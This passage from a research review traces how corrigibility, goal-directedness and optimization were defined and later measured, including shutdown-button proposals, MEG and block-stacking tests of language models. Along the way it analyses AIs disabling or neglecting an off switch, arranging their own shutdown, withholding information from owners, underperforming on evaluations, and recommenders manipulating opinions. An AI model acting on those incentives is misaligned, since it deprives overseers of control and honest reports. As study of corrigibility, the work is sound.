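One proposed solution, based on an idea of Stuart Armstrong's, pays the robot compensation when someone presses the button. The compensation equals what the robot would have expected to get if nobody had pressed it, minus what it expects from shutting down. Write N for the robot's expected value from normal work when nobody presses the button, S for its expected value from shutting down, and p for the chance of a press. The robot's expected total is then

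(1 − p) × N + p × (S + N − S) = N.

The chance of a press no longer affects the calculation. Leaving the button alone is now worth 10 and disabling it is still worth 9, so the robot leaves it alone.

But the robot has no incentive to keep the button working, either. If the button breaks and repairing it would leave the robot with 9 instead of 10, it won't make the repair, so it fails the requirement about repairing safety measures. The robot can also have an incentive to arrange its own shutdown. Suppose normal work is worth 14 when supplies arrive on time and 6 when they don't, with equal chances, and the robot can give up 1 to have somebody press the button whenever supplies are late. The button then goes unpressed only when supplies arrive on time, which raises N from 10 to 13, so the robot will make that arrangement.

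Soares and his colleagues found no proposal for a shutdown button that met all their requirements. Although this was disappointing, the requirements were useful as a definition of corrigibility because other people could see exactly which one each proposal had failed.

Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, used "corrigibility" more broadly in 2017. He wanted an AI that would help him work out whether he had built the right AI and correct his mistakes, keep him informed, help him understand his own preferences, and leave him in effective control. He thought this might be easier to achieve than it sounds, because a roughly corrigible AI would help people find and fix its flaws and so become more corrigible over time.

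A hypothetical AI bookkeeper stops the moment you press its shutdown button, never interferes with the button and never lies. It notices that you misunderstood one of its settings and are slowly losing money, but doesn't mention this because you haven't asked. It does well on the shutdown requirements but badly on Christiano's, because it isn't helping you stay informed or correct your mistake. A second bookkeeper tells you everything, but when you press the button in the middle of a bank transfer, it asks whether you really want to stop there. Christiano could count this as corrigible if you would want to be asked, but under the 2015 requirements it looks like the beginning of resistance.

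The shutdown requirements are narrow enough that one can prove a proposal fails them. Christiano's account covers more of what people want from a correctable machine, but "effective control" is about as open to interpretation as "corrigible". His version seems more useful for planning research but less useful for proofs.

### Who built on whose definition

The definitions of each concept share features. Nearly all the accounts of goal-directedness involve adapting to changed circumstances, all three accounts of optimization refer to some ranking or target, and both accounts of corrigibility include accepting correction. But the tic-tac-toe table, the three systems above and the silent bookkeeper show that definitions of the same concept can sort cases differently. Most of the definitions were verbal, so nobody could have proved them equivalent, and by 2022 there were too few measurements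 to tell whether they agreed. Most of the evidence against churn therefore has to come from later writers' use of the earlier definitions.

The copy of Shah's post on GreaterWrong, another site for reading LessWrong, lists 38 dated links to it from later posts and comments on LessWrong and the related EA Forum. Two are from December 2018, thirteen from 2019, ten from 2020, seven from 2021 and only six from the years since. Four are second copies of posts that appeared on both forums, seven are comments, and five are issues of a newsletter, so 38 overstates the amount of new work. About a dozen of the linked posts are mainly about goals, utility functions or what an optimizer is.

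Some of these writers engaged closely with what they linked to, though a link can also mean very little. Fernandez set out Shah's argument as two premises and a conclusion before replying to it. Katja Grace (2021), who argued that coherence still pushes systems toward goal-directed behavior, noticed that people meant different things by "goal-directed" and attached Shah's first name to the word whenever she meant his version. Shah added a reference to *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which came out after his post, when a reader pointed out that the post ought to refer to it.

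Writers on optimization tested their definitions against some of the same difficult cases. Hubinger and his colleagues discussed Filan's bottle cap, and so did Flint. The fourteen psychologists who defined intelligence in 1921 had no such shared cases, so none of them had to explain how their definition would classify one that another definition had got wrong.

Some writers also reinvented earlier definitions. Shimi and his coauthors couldn't tell whether Fernandez knew Dennett's work, though his proposal reads like a more exact version of it. A reader of their review asked why they hadn't discussed the "obvious" definition, under which a system is goal-directed if it is relevantly similar to a standard example that plans toward an explicit goal. Shimi replied that this also sounded like Dennett, and the reader largely agreed. The record on corrigibility is harder to interpret. Christiano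 used the word for a different question, and a proof that a button mechanism fails is little evidence about whether an AI will keep its owner informed.

The drop in links after 2021 could mean that people had absorbed the idea and no longer felt they had to cite it, or that they had moved on without settling anything. The argument over coherence continued. Later critics of Shah replied that training would remove an AI's tendency to trade fruit in circles, even if some strange utility function allowed it. Others answered that this adds the premise that training makes AI systems care about outcomes. They thought the premise was probably true but wanted people to state it.

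### Is there one thing to define?

All of this work assumes that there are correct definitions to find. Ngo questioned that assumption in his 2018 essay "Realism about rationality". He thought many people around MIRI expected intelligence and rationality to be like momentum, which physicists can describe with an equation. He suspected the two were more like an organism's evolutionary fitness. Biologists could hardly do without that concept, but they can't write a simple equation for it, because fitness depends on nearly everything about the organism and where it lives.

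If he is right, the search for an exact definition of goal-directedness will probably fail, but that doesn't make the concept useless. Ngo's own six traits seem to suit such a concept, because they are all matters of degree and he didn't give a formula for combining them.

In *Dreams of AI alignment* (2024), the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued more harshly that words such as "agent", "reward" and "optimization pressure" lead people to assume conclusions that nobody has argued for. He quoted an old memo about programmers who named part of a program UNDERSTAND and then believed that it understood. The memo recommended calling it G0034 and seeing whether anyone could still be persuaded that it did. Turner estimated that he had lost about 3,000 hours to such word games. In a footnote, he added that there was something weird, though he couldn't quite say what, about people who worry about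 "goal-directed optimizers", aren't sure what those are, and therefore decide to work on deconfusion.

One reader's explanation was that these people had no good evidence that they were studying a real thing with a proper definition to find, and that it might just be a useful high-level idea, like "chair". The reader compared them to someone who points at a blank map, says there is a dragon there, admits to not knowing what a dragon is, and starts classifying the subspecies.

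Another reader replied that AI agents already obviously pursue goals, mostly the instructions people give them, but agreed that defining goal-directedness might be a bit like defining "chair". That seems a fair answer to the dragon comparison, since we can find plenty of chairs without a definition, but it doesn't fully defend the arguments about AI risk. People infer from "goal-directed" that an AI will resist shutdown, whereas they draw no such conclusion from calling something a chair. To justify that inference, they need to know whether the systems we ordinarily describe as having goals are the ones that would resist.

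Some others who replied to Turner's post defended vague words, or at least argued for patience with them. One wrote that we don't yet have good definitions of "mind-type things", and that replacing "optimal" with a long technical phrase only gives the impression that we do. Another thought that people's intuitions about a word are often sound even when their definitions of it are wrong, and recommended checking arguments against a standard example. For the claim that an optimizer will want to take over the world, the example could be an AI that wants to make as many left shoes as possible, and one could then ask whether any real AI would "want" in that sense. A third commenter, "mesaoptimizer", reported no longer endorsing the concept of a mesa-optimizer.

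### What the applications require

The best defense of the search for definitions is that people need them for particular purposes, which limit the definitions they can accept. Shimi at first resisted this view. Just after the literature review, he argued against starting from the arguments about AI risk and working backward to the concept they need. Shah had told him that the review captured what people mean by goals reasonably well but wouldn't help much in understanding risk, which was why Shah wanted a definition. In *Applications for Deconfusing Goal-Directedness*, Shimi (2021) conceded that he had been wrong and set out what four applications would require of a definition.

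Most goals give a system reasons to stay switched on and acquire resources. Shimi wanted a definition under which only highly goal-directed systems would have these subgoals. He also wanted high goal-directedness to be sufficient for the problems in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, since he expected some dangerous systems to have no explicit goal or internal search. The definition had to include competent but imperfect players, such as AlphaGo, which plays Go extremely well but not perfectly, and an average chess player, who is still trying to win. Under the definition, a system that does whatever its overseer would approve of should also be less goal-directed than one that maximizes a score.

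Together, the first two requirements make it possible to refute a proposed definition with a single example. The definition is too narrow if it excludes a system that seeks resources, and too broad if it includes a system to which the arguments about learned optimization don't apply. No single example could have refuted the definition of intelligence as "the ability to carry on abstract thinking" in this way.

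The requirement about approval is weaker, because it fixes the answer in advance. A reader commenting on Shah's original post had asked in what sense "do what this other agent likes" isn't a goal, and said that excluding it felt like a patch. The person who replied mostly accepted this, keeping the distinction but dropping the claim that such a system isn't goal-directed. Shimi shared the intuition that approval-directed systems are less goal-directed but admitted he couldn't defend it convincingly.

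Working from applications also has a drawback, because different applications may need different definitions. An engineer inspecting a network for search needs something like Hubinger's definition, while someone predicting whether a machine will recover after a disturbance needs something like Flint's. If both use the word "optimizer", readers can mistakenly apply a conclusion about one kind of system to the other. Shimi himself reported that "mesa-optimizer" had consistently confused people, even though it was defined fairly carefully.

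Formalizing sooner wouldn't necessarily have helped. In *Traps of formalization in deconfusion*, Shimi (2021) warned people with mathematical training, himself included, against preferring an inaccurate formal version to the informal idea and then forgetting the idea. For example, defining goals as utility functions was exact and supported by theorems, but it counted a twitching robot as pursuing a goal perfectly.

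Defenders can also say that competing definitions are normal in a young field. Computability had three in the mid-1930s, and almost half a century passed between von Mises's definition of randomness and Martin-Löf's. By comparison, the four years from Shah's first post to the end of 2022 are not long. But during that half century, the people defining randomness were already proving that rival definitions let in the wrong sequences. The closest equivalents in alignment were Shah's twitching robot, Filan's bottle cap and the proposals for a shutdown button, where someone had written a definition or requirement exact enough for someone else to break.

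## Turning alignment definitions into measurements, 2022 to 2026

Like intelligence before it, goal-directedness now has several formulas, and researchers have used one of them to score language models.

### Systems that would have acted differently

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defined agents as systems that would adapt their behavior if their actions affected the world in a different way. This definition excludes a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock is very good at stopping water, much like Filan's bottle cap, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices to maximize profit fits the definition because it would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

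The main example in "Discovering Agents" (2022) is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9 and in the left square otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse slips the opposite way from the one it intends with probability 0.25. Heading right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, while heading left gets it with probability 0.3. If the ice gets worse and the probability of slipping rises to 0.75, heading left becomes the better choice. A mouse that learns about the ice and switches is an agent by the paper's definition.

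A similar experiment can show what the mouse wants. Suppose an experimenter makes the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues turned such experiments into an algorithm that identifies which variables are decisions and which are goals. They proved that the algorithm is correct under five assumptions. Real mice presumably violate one of these, that agents respond optimally to every change.

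The definition has some odd consequences. A thermostat is not an agent, because it would carry on as before if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room. But the thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because they would have designed it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room. A program trained by rewards usually stops being an agent when its training ends, although the training process is an agent. Language models seem to be an exception, since a trained model may well change its plan if told that the heater now cools the room. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents because humans would usually adapt if suitably informed.

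Kenton and colleagues also explained how their definition relates to earlier ones, including Dennett's, Flint's and Ngo's. They objected that Flint's doesn't specify which part of an optimizing system is the agent. They also used their definition to find a problem in 2021 work by Tom Everitt, one of their coauthors, and others. That work had argued that a content recommender would have no incentive to manipulate people's opinions if it maximized the clicks predicted by a model of the user. Kenton and colleagues pointed out that developers often build such a model from past clicks. The recommender's behavior then does depend on how people's opinions respond to its recommendations, so it might be influencing them in a goal-directed way.

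### How well a goal predicts behavior

The causal definition sorts systems into agents and non-agents. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree. It starts from Dennett's intentional stance, under which a goal is attributed to a system only if it helps predict the system's behavior.

To use this idea, one has to know what behavior a goal predicts. MacDermott and colleagues assume that a system pursuing a goal has some average level of success and is otherwise as random as possible. Entropy is a measure of randomness, so they call their measure maximum-entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a single decision it is

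MEG = the highest value of E[log P(action) − log(1/n)].

Here n is the number of available actions, and P(action) is the predicted probability of the action the system took. E is the average over what the system actually does. "Highest" means trying every level of success and keeping the prediction that works best. For several decisions, one adds the terms.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and walks toward it 80 percent of the time. The best prediction assigns a probability of 0.8 to walking toward the cheese and 0.2 to walking away. The average natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the mouse's actual move is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Assigning 0.5 to each direction would give ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always walks toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice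 between two actions, and a mouse that chooses at random scores 0.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because avoiding cheese so reliably is unlikely to be an accident, but they mention that one could add a minus sign to the score. Alexander and Hutter faced the same choice with agents that seek punishment. MacDermott and colleagues proved that rescaling the rewards doesn't change the score, and that a system always scores 0 for a goal it can't affect.

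If the goal is unknown, one can search a class of possible goals and take the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure with the goal known and with it unknown, in a simulated 4-by-10 grid where an agent has to reach the far corner without falling off a cliff while gusts of wind push it toward the edge. When they made the agent act randomly more often, both scores fell toward 0.

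They then made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four. The score for the true goal fell, although the agent was still playing optimally, because reaching a larger goal is weaker evidence of having aimed for it. The score with an unknown goal stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest of the goal squares, so the goal of reaching those particular squares predicted its moves better than its true goal did.

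### The choice of variables

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG depends heavily on which variables the goal can be about. If goals can be about the system's own actions, and the class of goals is flexible enough, every system that behaves predictably gets the maximum score, which is the same problem Shah illustrated with the twitching robot.

The problem arises even with two mice, one that always goes to the cheese and one that always turns left. The table gives their MEG scores when the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right.

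| What the goal can depend on | Always goes to the cheese | Always turns left |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the mouse gets the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Which way the mouse moves | 0 | 0.69 |
| Where the cheese is and which way the mouse moves | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Changing the variable reverses the ranking, just as changing the reference machine can reverse a ranking by universal intelligence. Most people would prefer the first row because they already know that mice like cheese.

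MacDermott and colleagues recommend leaving the system's own actions out of the goal and treating the score as a measure of how much evidence a set of variables provides of goal-directedness. A low score could therefore mean that nobody measured the right variable. This reading is reasonable, but it makes MEG less useful for finding a hidden goal, because an examiner has to guess roughly what the goal is about before measuring it.

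They mention that penalizing complicated goals is another way to deal with the twitching robot. Kosoy's measure does this, and of these measures it is the most closely based on universal intelligence. It uses the same sort of agents and simplicity weights over computable environments, but lets an examiner attribute any goal and any beliefs to the agent, with a penalty measured in bits.

The choice of reference machine matters much less for goal-directedness than for universal intelligence. Kosoy pointed out that changing the machine changes a goal-directedness score by at most a fixed number of bits. A policy with an infinite score on one machine has an infinite score on all of them, though no computer could run such a policy. For ordinary policies, the fixed number still matters when scores are close. If it is 10,000 bits, agents with scores of 50,000 and 60,000 could switch order on a different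 machine.

Kosoy also noticed that, with the goal and beliefs fixed, a modified version of Yudkowsky's measure of optimization is essentially the same as Kosoy's measure. The modified version replaces the share of outcomes with the share of programs that would do at least as well, giving short programs more weight. This was a remark in a forum discussion, not a published theorem, but it is the closest thing to an equivalence proof among the alignment definitions discussed here.

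But Kosoy's measure can't distinguish the two mice, because both follow rules so short that they score about 0. Orseau's measure also relies on compressing behavior, and Kenton and colleagues had similarly objected that a single choice between two actions is too simple to compress. Kosoy's measure relies on Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate an exact score for a language model.

### Language models stacking blocks

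MEG usually gives a low score to a system that tries hard and fails. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate trying from ability. Shah was one of the coauthors. They define goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and measure it as

(actual result − random result) / (best result the model's capabilities allow − random result).

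Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimeters high. Choosing blocks at random gives an average height of 15 centimeters. If the model measures blocks well enough to average 17 centimeters, but its towers average only 16.5, its score is (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75.

To find out how well a model's capabilities would allow it to perform a task, Everitt and colleagues tested the parts of each task separately. For example, they had a model estimate the height of a single block from noisy measurements, which it could repeat without limit, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of that size but always chose the blocks it estimated to be tallest.

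They gave eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic four main tasks in March and April 2025:

- building the tallest two-block tower after measuring the blocks;
- dividing blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible;
- building those two towers, while the program sometimes replaced the model's action with a random one or interrupted it with an extract from Wikipedia;
- doing the same without knowing the heights in advance.

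Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, and may have used their full capabilities except on the tasks that involved measuring, where they probably didn't. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, measured each block once, noted that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped only a little.

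GPT-4o's results show why the measure differs from ordinary performance. The model built specified towers almost perfectly, but it did no better than the other models when building was part of a larger task. It therefore scored lower than models that were worse at building specified towers.

This method assumes that a model uses its full ability on the small tasks. If it underperformed equally on the small tasks and the larger one, it would look fully goal-directed. Everitt and colleagues recognize this, and also point out that they measured only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. A model that stops measuring early may be pursuing another goal from its training, such as finishing quickly.

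### Do different measures rank the models alike?

Everitt and colleagues found that the models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. They also tried two simpler measures, borrowed from research on human motivation. In one, a tower of fifteen blocks kept falling, and they recorded how far the model got before giving up. In the other, they counted how many times a model measured a block when measuring was its only task.

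The falling tower and the number of measurements both ranked the models in a similar order, with exceptions. The falling tower results didn't match for the Gemini models, three of the eight tested. The number of measurements didn't match for Gemini 1.5 Flash, and its trend was much weaker with averages instead of medians, because some of the weaker models got stuck repeating the same measurement. These results are encouraging evidence that the measures have something in common, but one team designed them all and used the same world of blocks. Everitt and colleagues would ideally use hundreds of tasks in dozens of fields.

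No published study seems to have used both MEG and this newer measure on the same language models. A simple example shows that the two can disagree. One mouse has a poor nose, which points to the correct side 80 percent of the time, and it always follows its nose. Another has a perfect nose but goes the wrong way 10 percent of the time.

| Measure | Poor nose, always follows it | Perfect nose, sometimes wanders |
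|---|---|---|
| Everitt and colleagues | (0.8 − 0.5) / (0.8 − 0.5) = 1 | (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8 |
| MEG, using where the cheese is | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| MEG, using what the mouse smells | 0.69 | 0.37 |

MEG reverses the order if the mouse is modeled as reacting to the cheese's true position. If the mouse is modeled as reacting to what it smells, MEG gives the same order as Everitt and colleagues. So some of the disagreement between measures may disappear once researchers know what a system perceives.

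*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) evaluated goal-directedness in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model moved one step at a time through a grid with walls, toward a goal square. On 7 by 7 grids, 97.3 percent of its moves were the best available, compared with 78.7 percent on 15 by 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

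Arghal and colleagues then trained a small network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. At best, about three quarters of the reconstructed squares were correct, but the goal was usually near its true position. Averaged over grid sizes, about 58 percent of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the reconstructed map. They conclude that many of the model's failures come from an inaccurate internal map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

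The evidence for this is mixed. The true grid predicted about 87 percent of the model's moves, while the reconstructed map predicted 82.5 percent. Arghal and colleagues think the map may have scored lower because they reduced each blurry map to one position for the goal and one for the model. When they allowed several candidate positions, the maps explained more moves, but this also makes it easier for any move to count as right. Altering the model's internal activity changed its moves only when they altered every layer at once, so they haven't yet shown that the model uses the maps to choose its moves.

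They also put a key in some grids. When the key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model succeeded every time. When there was no door, it still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were toward the key. They suspect it had learned from games that keys mean progress. This looks like what Joe Carlsmith calls "messy" goal-directedness, in which behavior comes from a tangle of local habits and impulses, as when someone doesn't want a cookie until they walk past the jar. A single score can't distinguish a model drawn to keys from one that makes the same number of mistakes at random.

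### Is there a fact of the matter?

Some critics doubt that better experiments will settle the choice of variables. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They imagine a mouse in a maze with no cheese, where wandering at random is as good a way of finding cheese as any other. This isn't much of a problem for MEG, which gives the mouse a score of 0, because the mouse's behavior provides no evidence about whether it is seeking cheese.

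Their objection about detail is better. A mouse that goes to the cheese might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Each goal would lead to the same behavior in the maze but different behavior in a grocery store. The experiment with the enlarged goal had the same problem, since a narrower goal than the real one explained the agent's moves better. Testing in more situations rules out some candidate goals, but finer distinctions always remain.

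Rajcic and Søgaard also add a second mouse. If mouse A walks away from the cheese, mouse B has to work out whether A is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, while A may be reasoning about B in the same way. The calculations quickly become unmanageable. This may be the more serious practical obstacle for AI systems that interact with people and with each other.

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue that any measurement of agency requires a frame, which includes choices about where the system ends and its surroundings begin, what counts as a meaningful goal, and which changes in behavior count as adapting. For example, a broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees can be described as having the goal of setting the temperature to 20 degrees, so someone has to decide whether that goal is meaningful.

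They cite Kenton and colleagues, who had said much the same about their own definition. One of their examples is a common kind of learning program with two parts: a "critic" that predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an "actor" that takes the action the critic recommends. The algorithm finds two agents with different goals if the causal model includes the critic's predictions, but only one agent, which is trying to get reward, if the model leaves them out. Kenton and colleagues consider both descriptions accurate, at different levels of detail. They advise choosing variables that matter to the question and that somebody could measure and change, but acknowledge that the level of detail may affect whether the algorithm finds any agents at all.

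A measurement can be useful even if it depends on a frame. A passenger on a train is moving relative to the station and at rest relative to the seat, and physicists have rules for converting speeds from one frame to another. But Abel and colleagues haven't yet defined frames mathematically, and they leave open how to choose one. Until someone does this, two examiners who disagree about a model's goals may not be able to tell whether they disagree about the model or only about the frame.

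People are still proposing new accounts of agency. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) picks three dimensions (preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence) because they appear most often in the literature. It offers them only as a starting point, but Trifonov's count of definitions of life showed the weakness of choosing by frequency. *A Matter of Time* (2026) calls the criteria for agency unsettled and proposes four conditions. One is goal-directedness, which roughly means that a system tends to keep itself viable. A language model crossing a grid would score high on Arghal and colleagues' measure but might not count as goal-directed under this condition.

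The measures of goal-directedness in language models have more continuity, since later ones address specific faults in earlier ones. Some of that continuity comes from shared researchers such as Everitt, who coauthored the 2022 definition, MEG and the 2025 experiments.

### Corrigibility

By 2015 corrigibility had exact requirements, but no design met them. *Human Control* (2023) reports that this was still true, and gives formal examples of how several methods fail. An improved version of the compensation scheme produces an agent that prepares for every instruction and doesn't try to influence which one it gets, but has no incentive to keep the human properly informed. *Absolutist AI* (2023) says the research has reached "something of an impasse", because it is nearly impossible to keep an agent exactly indifferent to its shutdown button.

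Another method has the AI learn what people want by watching them and treating their instructions as evidence. The designer is free to choose the AI's starting beliefs, and that choice can determine whether it obeys. Suppose an AI starts out 99 percent sure that its owner wants a factory kept running at all costs. When the owner presses the shutdown button, it may conclude that the owner's hand slipped. If it started out less sure, the same design would shut down. *Human Control* notes that inaccurate starting beliefs can make such an agent ignore instructions meant to correct its important errors. AIXI had a similar problem when Leike and Hutter gave it starting beliefs that made it fear hell.

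*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) has the agent value being correctable instead of making it indifferent. The agent gets five separate scores, for deferring to humans, keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, having a low impact on the world, and doing its task. The scores are weighted so that no gain on a lower-weighted score can make up for a loss on a higher-weighted one. For the factory robot, the task is worth at most 10. If leaving the button alone were worth 100, the robot would get 105 on average by leaving it alone and 9 by disabling it.

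The paper proves that such an agent is exactly corrigible in a one-round game of incomplete information where a human can switch it off. A second theorem covers longer periods and agents that create other agents. It shows that if the agent has learned each of the five scores with only a small error and plans nearly optimally, its chance of violating any safety requirement stays below a calculable limit. The paper also proves that an agent can be corrigible without being beneficial, and vice versa. It claims that its own design is both, provided that the humans are reasonably vigilant.

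These guarantees are stronger than anything in the 2015 paper, but they apply only to agents that already have the five scores. To apply them to a language model, somebody would have to show that training had produced such scores and how large the errors were, which is at least as hard as measuring the model's goals. The designer also has to choose what each score covers. For example, if the score for telling the truth only penalizes false statements, the bookkeeper who silently watches you lose money would get a perfect score on it.
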